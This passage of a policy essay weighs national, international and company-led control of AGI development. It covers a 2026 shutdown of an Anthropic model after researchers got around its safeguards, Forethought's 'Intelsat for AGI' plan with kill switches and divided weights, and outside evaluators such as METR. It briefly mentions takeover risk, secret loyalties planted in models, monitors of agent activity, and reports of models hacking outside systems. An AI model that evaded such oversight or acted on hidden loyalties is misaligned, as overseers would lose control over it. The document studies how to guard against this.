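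The Manhattan Project's original purpose was to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned there was no German bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States used two against Japan in August. The project's purpose had shifted to defeating Japan, and it soon shifted again to competing with the Soviet Union. An AI project set up to beat China might also find new reasons to continue if China fell behind. Rules for stopping should therefore depend on how dangerous the models are, rather than on whether the original threat remains.

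According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists came to think that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project reckless. For example, it went ahead with the first nuclear test despite a very small risk of setting the atmosphere on fire.

Few people outside the project were in a position to object. Most members of Congress voted for its funding without knowing what it was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. The Interim Committee, a civilian body that began advising on the bomb in 1945, consulted a panel of four physicists, but they were not full members and the government did not have to follow their advice. Other scientists opposed the panel's view on using the bomb in Japan, in the Franck Report and a petition, but did not succeed. This is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants experts on the AGI board to have binding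 votes.

The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained the bomb's design. A modern AI project that needed trillions of dollars could not hide its existence from legislators, but it could still conceal its models' capabilities from them.

An AI project's leaders would have more reason to stop than the Manhattan Project's leaders did, because misaligned AI would threaten their own country, while the bomb mainly threatened the enemy. The danger that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere is a closer parallel because it threatened everyone, but physicists had calculated beforehand that this was extremely unlikely. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so its builders would be relying on disputed judgments, which are easier to skew in favor of going ahead.

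### The Fable shutdown

In June 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market within hours, without owning the company that made it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defense partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

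The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' views. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the technique gave users something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that in the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every other model the company tested could do the same, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

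The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export license for a particular transaction. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chips to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), no earlier order had been as broad.

The legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Those controls cover the release of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code. The government could reply that distillation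 lets users copy some of a model's abilities. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but noted that nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

A lawsuit followed on June 23, but negotiations ended the shutdown. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique over 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised officials earlier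 access to important new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government-required preview before their wide release in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The shutdown weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that regulation would be too slow, since it took only a single letter. But the order only controlled who could use the models, and Anthropic could still train new ones. A government that wanted to prevent AI takeover would need similar power over training and internal use.

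The government's quick action may also have been a mistake. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government withdrew one model over a capability shared by other models that it left available. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether the order was partly a punishment. They could judge the government's case because Anthropic could test competing models and was free to publish the results. Customers could also switch to those models. If a single project had supplied everyone, a mistaken shutdown would have left customers with no comparable model, and only the project itself could have run the tests.

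Anthropic's chief executive wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, and the company objected only that this order did not follow a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. Without them, a company has to guess what officials will accept. Bove points out that the threat of another shutdown put Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public at risk, which gave the company a reason to cooperate whether or not the order was legal.

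### The debate over nationalization

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to "oligarchs". He attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. As he describes it, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He also says the public can't tell whether AI researchers who predict human extinction are building something that dangerous or just promoting their companies.

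These are good reasons not to leave AI to its present owners, but they don't show that a government would be more careful. Governments can also hide their work from the public, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. Independent inspectors with access to the companies' models could provide the missing information without nationalization.

Thierer opposes every form of government ownership. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which companies try different ideas and find out which work. If the government owned a share of AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers general regulation, and broad taxes if the aim is to share the wealth.

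Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may see slower innovation as a benefit. Thierer's argument is harder to dismiss for safety research, because a single project would lose the independent attempts that rival developers make.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. A president who orders a nuclear strike causes harm directly and could kill millions within half an hour, whereas a chief executive who releases an AI model causes harm indirectly, when some of its many users misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Controlling one decision at the top is therefore not enough to control AI once the public has it.

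She thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can launch nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, some members of Congress want to limit it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a similar chain of command for superintelligence, because moving control from a chief executive to a president could leave just as much power with one person.

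Supporters of a national project could answer that it would make the nuclear comparison more accurate. If the project never released its best models, harm from misuse would depend on a few people's decisions, as it does with nuclear weapons. But unlike a bomb, a misaligned AI could act without anyone's order.

### Whether a national project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction rather than a recommendation. He expects AI to keep surprising people until scientists and officials agree that superintelligence is close, and the government then to act suddenly. He compares this to March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks because of Covid and Congress approved spending of more than 10% of GDP. He thought the trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, and that the mood in Washington would turn somber around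 2026 or 2027.

Part of this forecast has held up, since fear of an AI model's hacking ability led the government to intervene. But the government used a license requirement and then a voluntary agreement, and the companies stayed separate. This fits Hadshar and Davidson's reply, in Forethought's 2024 note, that government involvement need not mean a single project. Aschenbrenner's own comparison supports their point, because the Pentagon has bought aircraft from both Boeing and Lockheed Martin for decades without merging them.

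His prediction of "some form of government AGI project" could mean either heavy government involvement or a merger of all the frontier developers. Heavy involvement seems very likely and has arguably begun. A merger is much less certain, though his deadline is more than a year away and a worse incident than the Amazon report could change minds quickly.

Hadshar and Davidson give two further reasons why rising costs may not leave only one developer. Competition law creates strong pressure against monopolies, and competing projects may produce enough new ideas to justify the cost of duplicated work. They also suggest a rule requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, competitors would then be at most about a year behind, though thieves would have more places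 to steal the weights from.

Hadshar and Davidson do agree with supporters of centralization that if a single project is coming, people should start working on a good version early. This is worth doing even if a merger is fairly unlikely. In the earlier example with an r of 0.5, strong checks improved a merged project by 5.3 points, while avoiding a merger with weak checks saved only 1.6. If there is a 30% chance of a merger with weak checks, preparing strong ones is worth about 1.6 points and preventing the merger is worth about 0.5. An opponent of centralization who accepted those figures would have more reason to help design the project than to campaign against it, provided the checks would hold and planning for a merger did not lead the government to attempt one without them.

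## An international project, and the three forms compared

Several governments could share control of a single AI project, so that a president who wanted to misuse it would need help from abroad. Centralizing improves safety mainly because a lone developer can pause without losing its place to a rival, however many governments oversee it. But the risk of dictatorship should fall as more governments gain the power to refuse their help.

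William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, expects a coalition of democracies to resist authoritarian rule better than one democracy would. Each member would worry that the others might dominate it, so it would insist on checks. Few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so if one member elected a leader who did, most of the others probably would not have one. This helps only if the other members can stop that leader.

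In the earlier example with an r of 0.5, the expected loss was 24.0 points with several projects and 25.6 with one project under weak checks. Suppose adding foreign partners to the single project cut the chance of lasting power concentration from 25% to 15% and left the chance of AI takeover at 15%. The expected loss would then fall to 21.4, and centralizing would become worthwhile. But a coalition might also make slower or worse decisions. If that raised the chance of AI takeover above about 17.8%, several projects would again be better.

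### How "Intelsat for AGI" would work

MacAskill's plan, published in January 2026, copies the structure of Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later, as could other countries and companies worth over $1 trillion.

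Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 calculations per training run. A member could exceed it only with the project's approval, and inspectors would check that the new model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a related argument for restricting only the most dangerous abilities while promoting helpful ones, such as forecasting. Forethought isn't sure this is technically possible. One difficulty is that a model that writes excellent software for banks can probably write it for AI researchers too.

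The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because he cares more about the developer's ability to stop and start.

Countries that stayed out but gave up frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the project's equity, half divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get roughly 1%. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. For China, 1% is a small reward for giving up its frontier program, so the plan would have to rely on the trade threat, the promise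 about sovereignty, or China's fear of a catastrophe.

The United States would also have to want the project. Allies could share the cost, send researchers, and guarantee the project first claim on scarce chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a rival project, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill admits that many of these threats are far from what governments would consider today. He thinks governments would act differently if they believed superintelligence was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it.

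### How far the votes constrain the United States

The plan gives the United States most of the equity, and votes follow equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the vote, can pass them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds, and the United States and all the other founders together have just enough, with 67%. Nothing can pass against the United States' wishes, because everyone else combined has only 48%.

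To pass a major decision, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote, or about 31% of the votes it doesn't hold. It could get them from countries that bought shares later, without the support of any other founder. Opponents would need more than two-thirds of the votes outside the United States to block the decision. The other founders could not block it by themselves.

The voting rule could be weaker still, because shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and could make even major decisions alone. It would also have 67.5% of the votes at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%. The treaty could prevent this by counting unsold and non-voting shares in the total, but the draft doesn't mention the problem.

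A separate rule would give the allies much more influence. In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Any four of the other founders could then block the United States, however many shares it controlled. But the draft treaty at the end of the same note omits this rule, and without it the coalition would be close to an American project with foreign investors.

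The major decisions include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to put on the values developers train into it. MacAskill suggests that these limits should forbid loyalty to any one person or country, so four allies could refuse to approve a model built to obey the president. They would still need access to the training data to detect a secret loyalty.

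The list doesn't include starting or pausing a training run, and it is unclear whether "deploying" a model covers using it inside the project. The risk of AI takeover depends heavily on both. A scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a project needs as its models become more capable, would also need two-thirds of the votes. A strict policy could require a pause automatically. If the policy left the choice open, the United States could decide alone to continue.

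MacAskill deliberately limits foreign influence to a few important decisions. Forethought argues that this provides most of the benefits of an international project, while American control of daily work keeps the project fast and acceptable to Washington. This is a reasonable compromise for preventing a dictatorship if the treaty includes the founders' veto. It does less to prevent an AI takeover, because the American government could still run the project recklessly.

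### Kill switches, divided weights and a deadline

A president could ignore a vote, so the plan includes physical checks. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the United States tried to take full control after building AGI, its allies could shut the data centers down.

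The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of the key. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which hides a secret number in a curve and gives each participant one point on it. If the curve is a straight line, any two points are enough to find the line and the secret, but one point reveals nothing. A more complicated curve can require six points, so any six founders could unlock the weights, but five would learn nothing about the key.

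Divided weights protect a model in storage, but the project has to unlock the model to run it, and a government that seized a working data center might be able to copy it. The kill switches would then have to work before the government could disable them. The switches are therefore most useful early, while the allies can still inspect the data centers and the project's AI can't help anyone defeat them.

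If any ally could trigger the switches alone, it could do so by mistake or use them for blackmail. If each of the eight allies had a 2% chance per year of wrongly shutting the project down, the chance that at least one would do so is about 15% a year. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a way to avoid this. Each country regularly sends the data centers a coded message, and the data centers keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If nine founders sent messages and the machines needed six, at least four countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the project.

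The United States might reject such switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. An American government that broke the agreement would then keep half of the computing power, or more if it owned chips abroad. It would lose much of its lead, which might deter it, but the allies could not stop the project completely.

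The agreement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI arriving, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought thinks people will design better institutions with more time and help from AI. But five years could be long enough for superintelligence to arrive and for the United States to become far stronger than its partners. A deadline a few months after AGI would give the partners a better bargaining position but less time to think.

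### What Intelsat's history shows

The United States had a large lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the government chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would mostly have served rich countries.

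Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962. Two years later, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The talks were quick because few countries took part and those countries postponed the hardest disagreements.

At first, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5 points from other members. This was initially about 31% of the votes the United States didn't hold, almost exactly the same as in MacAskill's plan. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 points, so the United States also needed some European support. For certain decisions, such as budgets and launches, another 8.5 points were enough if members hadn't agreed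 after 60 days. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

In 1973, permanent agreements capped the American share at 40% and began transferring management from an American company to Intelsat. The United States had accepted limits on important decisions and later gave up its majority despite its commanding lead, which is the best historical evidence that the plan is possible.

However, the United States had little to gain by breaking the Intelsat agreement, because it could not use a satellite network to disarm its partners or replace their workers. All sides also expected American dominance in satellites to shrink, which made it easy to promise to renegotiate later. An intelligence explosion could instead increase American dominance, and Forethought acknowledges that this might make the United States less willing to give up control.

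Military use was also easier to separate from commercial use with satellites than it would be with AGI. Armed forces built their own classified satellite systems, but the same AGI could serve both companies and armies. Forethought thinks this makes a small membership more practical, since close allies already share sensitive information.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, but it didn't have to stop a determined rival. The Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, which stayed small and endangered nobody. A ban on frontier AI training would have to work against the countries most eager to break it, because even one misaligned superintelligence could be fatal.

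Two years is fast for an international agreement, but it is longer than any American company's lead over its Chinese rivals. Allies have more bargaining power now than they had when negotiating over satellites, because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips. They might win better terms, but they could also hold out for longer.

Forethought does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than its alternatives, or that its history proves an international AGI project would be good. Intelsat shows that countries can form such an agreement, but it was never tested by a member with the power to dominate all the others.

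### The first AGI project as a world government

A coalition's voting rules could eventually apply to far more than AI. Forethought argues in "AGI and World Government" that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. If the AI obeys the project's board and an intelligence explosion gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board would decide how to use that advantage. It could share the AI or hand power back to existing governments, but nobody could force it to.

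Who builds the AGI affects how easily others could prevent this. A company is the easiest to stop, because its own government can take control of it. Other countries can pressure a single government to share the model by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A multilateral project would be the hardest to stop, since it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies, and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Adding members therefore strengthens a project's internal checks but leaves fewer outsiders strong enough to resist it, so a coalition with poor internal checks could be more dangerous than a national project.

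Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that represents the whole world equally. Its most practical reason is that the United States would not give up so much power, and pushing for global democracy might lead it to build AGI alone.

It also argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people with influence by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to the world's eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison covers the range of moral views that would shape the future, but not whether a coalition would protect people who had no vote in it, so Forethought also wants outsiders to receive major benefits and credible promises.

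Its most controversial reason is that a global vote might favor authoritarian rule. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of a strong leader or the army running their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31%. The difference is large, but people's views on how their own country should be run are weak evidence of how governments would vote on AGI. Even 31% is high enough that a democratic coalition can't assume its members will stay democratic.

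Forethought wants fixed voting shares because AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, for example by creating digital citizens. With one vote per person, the fastest-growing country could take over. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Fixed, weighted shares avoid both problems, but they could become very unfair as populations changed.

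### Why MacAskill has become more hesitant

MacAskill still tentatively considers an international project the most desirable feasible option. He expects it to be more legitimate than an American project and less likely to produce a dictatorship, but also more bureaucratic and harder to secure against spies. His main worries are that the project would be very unusual, that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and that the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

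In the plan's footnotes, Forethought reports becoming more hesitant since first writing it, because it now thinks a fairly mild intelligence explosion is more likely if only better software drives it, and that ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. A mild explosion would give competitors more time to catch up and reduce the need for a single project to prevent a sudden loss of control. If companies solve alignment because customers want reliable AI, a single project has little misalignment risk left to remove. Either change lowers the benefit of centralizing, but the project's leaders would still hold unusual power.

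Someone who expects a sudden explosion, or who doubts that customers can detect a system that hides its aims, has no reason to share this hesitation. Forethought published the plan unfinished and doesn't currently intend to continue that line of research, so gaps such as the missing rule on founders' consent remain.

### Other international designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter plan. MAGIC would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training runs above 10^24 calculations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft. The United States and China could lead it together, and any country could join, but only a vetted group would see the most sensitive research. The project would first try to build provably safe models that matched existing ones, whereas MacAskill's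 would begin with larger training runs. If MAGIC failed at this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

MAGIC does more to reduce racing and American dominance than MacAskill's plan does. But Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately don't discuss whether MAGIC is politically possible. They expect it to grow out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries, so those governments would first have to agree to stop.

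According to Forethought, a project run by the United Nations would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China. It would also involve more concessions to authoritarian governments, and a disagreement in the Security Council could paralyze it. The United States avoided the UN when it created Intelsat, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to delay the talks and developing countries to demand one vote each. Bostrom adds that secrets would be very hard to keep in a project with staff from nearly 200 countries, and that no international organization runs a frontier AI project.

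A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would not by itself centralize development, because other developers could carry on as before. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank CFG, proposes an AI laboratory run by European countries and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Representatives of the member governments would make the main strategic decisions, and researchers would look for ways to make AI more reliable. The laboratory would add a competitor, but it might still improve safety by trying approaches that companies neglect.

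Such a laboratory could struggle to reach the frontier. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to open a joint laboratory in 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion, a small fraction of what CFG thinks necessary. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that unless other developers pause, a new laboratory would stay two or three generations behind. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful that countries other than the United States and China could build competitive models together, partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from those countries or work there. But by their figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

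Bostrom's proposal, Open Global Investment, would leave AI development to one or more companies, in which people and governments everywhere could buy shares. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could halt development until a company met them, but it would promise not to seize the company. Chinese investors could profit from an American success and would have some shareholder votes, so China might feel less need to race. The model relies on existing company law, so it could start at once, while a treaty might take years. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

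Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. But voting power would depend on wealth, and the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the American government. *Open Global Investment*, an overview of the debate, reports the objection that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise not to nationalize the company. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country to honor its commitments. However, a government would gain far more by seizing a company with superintelligence than by refusing to repay its debts.

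### Comparing company, national and international control

A coalition would add few chips to an American project. According to figures from Martinet and colleagues, all countries except the United States and China together have about 10% of the world's AI computing power. Even if they all joined, the project would have only about 13% more computing power than the United States has alone. The allies' control over chipmaking machines could matter more, because they could use it to slow rivals.

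A coalition would also take longer to set up, which could cancel its advantage. In the example at the start of this section, the expected loss was 25.6 points with a national project under weak checks and 21.4 with a coalition. Suppose the coalition took a year longer to set up, and companies kept racing during that year. The coalition would then be better only if the extra year added less than about a 5% chance of AI takeover.

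One form can also lead to another. A government could take over a leading company and later admit allies, but the allies would have less to bargain with once the project was far ahead. So they would need to secure their veto early, even if the details were settled later, as they were with Intelsat.

In the table, the international form is MacAskill's coalition, and "capture" means one person or a small group gains control of the project. The entries are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

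| | One company with a long lead | National project | Coalition of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of setting up | Immediate once the company has the lead, but nobody can schedule that | Probably a year or more, because companies have to merge and Congress has to pay, though emergency powers could shorten this | Probably two years or more, because several governments have to agree |
| Likely lead | A few months at present, because American companies are close together | Up to the whole American lead over China, minus time lost in the merger | Similar to a national project, because allies add few chips and more bureaucracy |
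| Risk of capture | High inside the company, but its government can step in while it is still stronger | High, because the president would command both the project and the army | Lower if four allies can block major decisions and the kill switches work, and otherwise close to that of a national project |
| Rivals' reaction | Other companies race to catch up, while China has less reason for alarm than if a government were in charge | China may speed up, steal the model or sabotage the project, because it looks like a bid for dominance | Similar, though shared benefits might calm some outsiders and the trade ban might anger others |
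| Accountability | To shareholders and regulators, so the public has only indirect influence | To American voters, Congress and courts, if secrecy doesn't keep them uninformed | To several elected governments, though most of the world has little or no vote |
| Feasibility | Needs no new law or treaty, but no company has a long enough lead today | Possible with existing government powers and money from Congress, but companies and opponents of nationalization would resist | Hardest, because the United States has to accept limits on its power and eight allies have to agree to them |

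## Whether several regulated developers could be as safe

All three forms of centralization give a few leaders power that competing developers would otherwise share. Accepting this makes sense only if no less drastic option would be about as safe. In theory, a common speed limit would be. In Gan's model of the race between AI companies, such a limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, the same reduction as leaving only one company. But the model assumes that every company obeys the limit.

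Several regulated developers could be a better choice than a single project even if they were slightly less safe, because they spread power more widely. In the earlier example with an r of 0.5, a single project with strong checks cut the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 15% and had an expected loss of 20.3 points. If rules for several developers left the chance of lasting power concentration at 10%, the developers would match that loss by cutting the chance of takeover to about 16.1%. They would do better than a project with weak checks even if the chance of takeover stayed at 20%.

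The rules would also have to account for the risk added by each additional developer. Each of five developers would have to be about five times safer than the single project for the total risk to be the same, unless most of the risk comes from flaws that the developers share.

### Common rules and outside assessors

The United States has started to agree on common rules with its AI companies, but the rules are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside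 auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord set no dates, but in December the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company promised |
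|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord covers training as well as deployment, which is a strength because the most dangerous models may never be released. But it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company that ignored a bad audit would break no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord leaves room for later laws.

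Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside the company had seen the danger, so better monitoring would not have been enough unless someone could also make executives act.

A law could use penalties to make breaking safety rules unprofitable. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion by breaking a rule, and auditors have a one-in-four chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $40 billion, or $30 billion if the company also lost what it had gained. If auditors caught four violations in five and the company lost its gains, the fine would only have to exceed $2.5 billion. How well regulation of several companies works therefore depends heavily on how much outsiders can see of what the companies do.

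Outside evaluators can see more than they could a year ago. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but it describes that work as assessing particular capabilities before release. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders the same kind of access as employees, including to its training processes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun doing this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Access to training should also make secret loyalties easier to find.

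Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require them to remove some sensitive findings from their reports, but it can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR had less freedom when it assessed several companies early in 2026. It tested their best internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, but it could disclose only the private information that the companies approved, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

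A disagreement over wording shows what such access can achieve. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the document, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public would not have learned this without an outside reader, but it still had to trust METR because it could not see most of the evidence.

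Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies and share a research center with some of them, which Gyges thinks would disqualify a financial auditor. METR is more independent financially. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models, and it reports raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

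Gyges also thinks METR has too few people. If all six employees spent their time only on reading records of agent activity, at 20 a day each, they would read about 0.6% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag every week. They could do more by testing whether the monitors work. Hiring many more assessors would also help, but each one is another possible source of leaks. METR says attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information.

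The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and a regulator can act on what they find. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR's reports would be far more useful to a government that had the power to stop a training run.

The government's review of new models is voluntary too. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order in June lets officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A review at that stage comes too late to prevent a takeover by a model that a company already uses internally. The review is also secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework behind it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government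 priority access.

States can make their own binding rules. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report incidents of critical harm and sets up a state oversight office, according to *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*. An office that doesn't answer to the president is a useful second check, but reporting rules alone can't slow a race between developers.

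### One project for pretraining, many companies for everything else

Another way to limit concentration is to keep the monopoly but make it much narrower. Forethought's design limits the project to pretraining and safety testing. In a fuller version, the project would also train AI agents to help with its own research and test whether methods of adapting models are safe, but it could do nothing else. More than five companies would compete to turn its models into products and test them for particular uses.

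This would stop Western companies from racing to pretrain the most capable model. As long as someone enforced the limits on the project, it could not charge monopoly prices to the public, decide what people used AI for, or use its AI for political lobbying.

But the design mainly restricts the project's external activities, and an intelligence explosion would happen inside the project. The project would have the best AI research agents months before anyone else, and its leaders could misuse them without selling anything. All the companies' products would also come from the same base models. If the project planted a secret loyalty in those models that survived later training, the companies would spread it without knowing, and comparing their products might not reveal it.

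The companies might also race to train models after pretraining, when models gain many of their skills, for instance by being rewarded for completing tasks. Someone would have to limit that training and inspect every company that did it. Giving the companies the model's weights would let them adapt it freely, but the weights could then be stolen from more places. If the weights stayed on the project's computers, the project could watch its customers' work and cut off anyone it disliked.

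Requiring the project to share slightly older models would keep outsiders from falling too far behind. If the rule defined "older" in months, the gap would widen as progress sped up. Forethought's version sets the threshold at a tenth of the best model's effective compute, which would keep the gap at about tenfold. However, a model that far behind might not detect that a better one was hiding something.

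The sharing rule could also apply to several competing companies. A leader that had to sell its rivals nearly equal models would gain less by being first. In Gan's model, the prize for leadership causes most of the racing, so shrinking it could make both development safer and power less concentrated. The rule would also reduce what companies could earn from research, which is a drawback for anyone who wants AI to advance quickly.

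### A verified slowdown with China

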